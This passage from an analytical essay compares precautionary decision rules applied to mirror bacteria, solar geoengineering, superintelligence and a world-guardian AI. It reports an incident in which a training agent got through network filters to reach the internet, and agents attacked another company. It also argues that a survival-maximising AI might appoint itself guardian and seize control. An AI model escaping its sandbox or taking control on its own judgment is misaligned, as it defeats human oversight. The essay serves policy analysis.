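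Much of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, partly because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell, but the more of the cell's machinery they learn to build in mirror form, the closer they come to building a mirror bacterium. Banning only the bacterium might come too late, while banning everything that could lead to it would stop useful work on drugs. Daniel Steel's efficiency test would favor the narrowest ban that still keeps anyone from building the bacterium.

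Gardiner's conditions fit this case better than any of the others. The catastrophe is realistic, nobody has reliable odds, and humanity would lose little by giving up the bacterium as long as research on the molecules continues. A worldwide ban would prevent this disaster if everyone obeyed it. The guardian would have to enforce the ban, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible method of detecting mirror life that might help.

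Expected value also favors a ban unless the risk is small. If mirror bacteria would raise the worth of the world from 1 to 1.001, perhaps by making some drugs cheaper, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 0.1%. A 5% chance of an escape and a 10% chance that the escape would kill everyone give a 0.5% chance of extinction, which is too high. The large bonus lowers the limit to about one in a billion, so it almost certainly leads to a ban, which strong precaution also requires.

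More's principle, at least when read strictly, weighs against a ban. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the danger is hypothetical, and More gives hypothetical dangers the lowest priority. Those who want a ban would have to show that the harm has a significant probability. Biologists can test parts of the argument, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, but they cannot test the whole organism without making it. A proactionary guardian might therefore let them make it to settle the question, and if the warning was right, the result would come too late to be useful.

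### Solar geoengineering

Planes could cool the Earth by spraying tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect in 1991, when it put 15 to 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Smith and Wagner's *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs* (2018) estimates that a modest program would cost about $2.25 billion a year in its first 15 years, which a single rich country could easily afford.

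Spraying might shift rainfall that billions of people depend on and damage the ozone layer. The most serious danger is that it could stop abruptly. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but carbon dioxide remains for centuries, so most of the hidden warming would return within a decade or two. *Double catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how a war or pandemic could stop the program, leaving survivors to face very rapid warming just after their societies had collapsed. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that this is less likely than people often assume, because temperatures would take months to rise noticeably and several countries could restart the spraying in that time.

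Not spraying also risks crop failures, deadly heat and the collapse of ice sheets. Governments have already appealed to precaution on both sides. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 calls for precautionary measures against climate change and its effects. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity cited the precautionary approach when they asked countries to hold off on large-scale geoengineering until there was an adequate scientific basis for it.

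Strong precaution forbids spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, because nobody can show that it is safe. It also forbids the emissions that make spraying tempting, yet suddenly ending fossil fuel use would cause enormous harm. If a government began spraying anyway, the rule that had forbidden it to start would eventually forbid it both to continue and to stop.

Gardiner's principle does not settle the choice, since a catastrophe is possible either way. In a 2010 essay, Gardiner objected that the argument that geoengineering may be the "lesser evil" in an emergency hides the better option of cutting emissions, and that preparing for the emergency may make people less willing to prevent it. That is a good argument about what governments should do now, but if they failed to cut emissions in time, a guardian would still have to decide whether to use geoengineering.

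More's principle permits spraying because warming is a known and proven threat, harm from the particles is less certain, and those who want a restriction must prove their case. Under an expected-value rule, the decision depends on the chance that spraying stops abruptly. If the world is worth 1 without spraying, 1.02 while spraying lasts, and 0.9 after an abrupt stop, a guardian should permit spraying when that chance is below about 17%. Settling the disagreement between Baum's group and Parker and Irvine would therefore help the guardian decide.

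The large survival bonus makes the decision depend almost entirely on extinction, which is probably the least likely outcome of either option. Suppose the AI estimates the chance of extinction from climate change at 0.1% without spraying and 0.08% with it. The difference of 0.02 percentage points, multiplied by a bonus of one million, is worth 200 units, while everything else in the world is worth about one. The AI would therefore impose the spraying even if it ruined the harvests of half the planet. If the second estimate rose from 0.08% to 0.12%, the AI would forbid the spraying, even though nobody can estimate these chances to within 0.02 percentage points.

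### Superintelligence in late 2026

AI companies and governments are already choosing rules for superintelligence, and the proposals resemble different ones.

OpenAI's most recent pause followed an accident on September 20, 2026, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant the agent to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Ord and colleagues described this kind of error, in which a false assumption makes a safety argument useless for judging the risk.

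Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had also slowed its training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

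The September pause is closer to More's learning by trial and error than to precaution, because training went ahead until something went wrong. But the condition for restarting put the burden of proof on the developer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

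OpenAI now wants developers to bear that burden before accidents as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This is strong precaution with a lower standard of proof, since OpenAI says it cannot yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. But a company that reviews its own safety case decides for itself whether its training may continue.

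On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that AI should "maximize human empowerment", a goal whose difficulties the previous section discussed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier.

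This proposal resembles the threshold rule that Stefánsson examined. Developers are free below the line and bear the burden of proof once they reach it. As with that rule, each part can pass while the whole fails. The proposal also limits ability rather than danger, and a model that predicts text well may be safe or unsafe depending on what it can access and what it tries to do. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Newton (2026) points out in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that no single laboratory or country could enforce a cap, and that the means to enforce one don't exist yet.

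Dario Amodei's proposal is closest to expected value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wants to slow AI down without halting it, and thinks one or two extra years spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long halt would delay those cures. He weighs the reduction in risk against the delay in benefits, much as Bostrom does in his timing models. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check whether it kept its commitments.

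The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. The statement has 71,390 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signers. The first condition is strong precaution with a high standard of proof, and the second is a demand for consent, like the one Häggström made of Bostrom.

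In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Sanders told the Senate that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes critics who consider Amodei's proposed slowdown law too weak and prefer such a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British lawmakers have asked for a ban and that the government has declined.

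The American bill would also ban any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that this punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This proactionary objection fails if civilization might not survive the first serious harm. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. *Reason*'s better objection is that, by the sponsors' own description, AI already in use has some of the listed traits, so the bill would forbid much more than its title suggests. Mirror molecules raise the same problem, because a rule against anything that could lead to a catastrophe may forbid many useful steps that come before it.

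President Trump's position looks proactionary in practice. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but the reason he gave was the country's lead over China, not the freedom to innovate.

What would the five rules decide? Strong precaution forbids superintelligence, since nobody has shown that it is safe. More's principle permits it, with liability and targeted restrictions for proven failures such as the attack on Hugging Face. Gardiner's principle does not apply if Amodei is even roughly right about the diseases, because people would give up a great deal by avoiding the risk. (Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin ignores benefits, so it forbids superintelligence.)

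The result of an expected-value calculation depends on which expert the guardian believes, and sometimes on when it asks. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in human extinction. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, putting the existential risk above 50%. If superintelligence would double the worth of the world, the breakeven risk is 50%, so the guardian would allow it on Hinton's first figure and forbid it on his second. The pencil objection, that tiny probabilities would forbid everything, doesn't apply here because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the estimates for AI are far from tiny.

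With the bonus of one million, the AI would forbid launching superintelligence if that added a risk above about one in a million. But if a successful launch would also remove the 2% chance of extinction from other dangers, the AI would accept a launch risk of up to 2%. It would prefer to wait if waiting lowered the total risk further.

### The guardian itself

The best-known argument for something like a guardian is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Before the 1930s, nobody knew that making a nuclear bomb would be much harder than that.

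Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. If one person in a million would use a nuclear bomb that was easy to make, the world has 8,000 such people. A police force with a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them would still have only about a 0.03% chance of stopping them all. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.9987% chance of stopping each one.

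That is why Bostrom considers preventive policing on a scale no state has tried. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and computers screening the recordings for signs of danger. He does not recommend building this now, and acknowledges that it could enable a permanent tyranny. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists, though he doesn't claim to have shown that one does. He concludes that societies have some reason to develop the ability to respond. Surveillance would not help with every black ball, however, because some could come from people with no bad intentions, such as physicists whose collider unexpectedly destroyed the Earth.

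Muehlhauser and Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), raise the main technical objection to Goertzel's version of a guardian. They suggest that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. "Most, if not all" leaves room for Goertzel's reply that his Nanny would not keep rewriting itself. But a developer who can solve most of the problems may be only a few years from solving the rest, which would make 200 years of the Nanny hard to justify.

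Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's system would itself be superintelligent and hard to control. Turchin instead proposes an "AI police" made of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks such as recognizing suspicious behavior. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, then use worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

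This makes the guardian less likely to develop goals of its own, but people would still decide whom it watches and stops. Turchin mentions that China already uses a more limited system against ordinary crime. A single government would have to win a decisive advantage over its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons, and then give up its power once the danger passed. Much of the problem would therefore be political rather than technical, and hardly easier to solve. Narrow systems may also be too weak to police laboratories that now use AI to speed up their own research.

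Any guardian might also become impossible to remove, even if it didn't resist. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that as people hand more decisions to AI systems, those systems become steadily harder to replace, even if they stop being obedient. After 50 years of a guardian's protection, people might have let their own laboratories, inspectorates and treaties decay. Switching it off would then expose them to all the postponed dangers at once, just as abruptly ending solar geoengineering would expose them to the warming it had suppressed.

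An off switch creates its own difficulty, because somebody has to control it. Suppose five governments can each turn the guardian off alone, and each has a 1% chance every year of doing so to build something forbidden. The guardian then has less than a 1% chance of staying on for a century. If all five have to agree, it will probably stay on, but so would a guardian with a terrible flaw, as long as one of the five benefited from the flaw. Requiring three of the five would help with both problems, though three governments could also conspire.

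#### How the rules judge it

Strong precaution forbids building its own enforcer:

1. A guardian with power over the whole world might cause enormous harm, through a flaw in its design or through the people who control it.
2. Strong precaution therefore restricts the guardian until its proponents show that it is safe.
3. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, showing this takes most of the knowledge needed to build a safe superintelligence.
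4. Nobody has that knowledge yet, so the rule forbids the guardian.

One of the main reasons to build the guardian is to hold back unsafe superintelligence. That reason would be weaker once somebody had the knowledge, though the guardian might still be useful against engineered diseases.

A worldwide system of surveillance and force would be among the most dangerous technologies ever built, so it would be odd to exempt the guardian from a rule about dangerous technologies, even if a supporter argued that it is a precaution and not an activity. If people built the guardian anyway and told it to follow strong precaution, it could not show that its continued operation was safe or that shutting down was safe.

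Gardiner's principle does not settle whether to build a guardian AI, because a black ball might end civilization without one and a flaw in the guardian might end it too. Taleb and colleagues warn against new interventions with unforeseen effects, which counts heavily against building one.

The proactionary principle would presumably let developers build a guardian, since it is a new technology. But giving the guardian the power to stop other people would restrict nearly everyone's freedom to innovate, so its supporters would have to prove that the threat justified the restriction. More's rule would therefore allow a guardian that gives advice but would be very unlikely to allow one that gives orders.

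For the other two rules, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century without a guardian. A working guardian would raise this to 99%, but there is a 5% chance that the guardian would have a flaw that kills everyone, and its surveillance would lower the value of the world from 1 to 0.9. The chance of survival with the guardian is 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%. The expected value is about 0.85 with the guardian and 0.90 without it, so the expected-value rule forbids building it. The survival-weighted AI builds it, and would for any survival bonus above about 1.3. It would refuse only if the chance of a fatal flaw were above about 9%.

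An AI with this objective might also appoint itself guardian. If it estimated that taking control would raise humanity's chance of survival even slightly, it would have a reason to try. That estimate would depend partly on its own judgment of how likely it was to be flawed.

### The verdicts side by side

| Case | Strong precaution | Catastrophe-only precaution (Gardiner) | Proactionary principle | Expected value | Survival bonus of one million |
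|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliders | Permits if the safety review counts as proof | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids, if it allows for errors in the safety argument |
| Mirror bacteria | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Forbids if the risk is above about 0.1% | Forbids |
| Solar geoengineering | Forbids, but may also forbid stopping | No verdict | Permits | Permits if an abrupt stop is unlikely | Imposes or forbids it, whichever makes extinction less likely |
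| Superintelligence | Forbids | No verdict | Permits | Permits if the risk is below 50% and the world's worth doubles | Forbids, unless it lowers the total risk |
| The guardian | Forbids | No verdict | Permits building it, but not giving it power | Forbids | Builds it |

The rules come closest to agreeing about mirror bacteria, where a ban would sacrifice little and the only obstacle is More's burden of proof. Gardiner's principle gives no guidance on the last three cases, where a guardian's decision would affect the most people. Strong precaution and the large survival bonus both forbid mirror bacteria and, at experts' current risk estimates, superintelligence. They differ on the guardian, because strong precaution requires somebody to first rule out the danger of the guardian's power, while the survival-weighted AI accepts that power in return for a few percentage points of safety.
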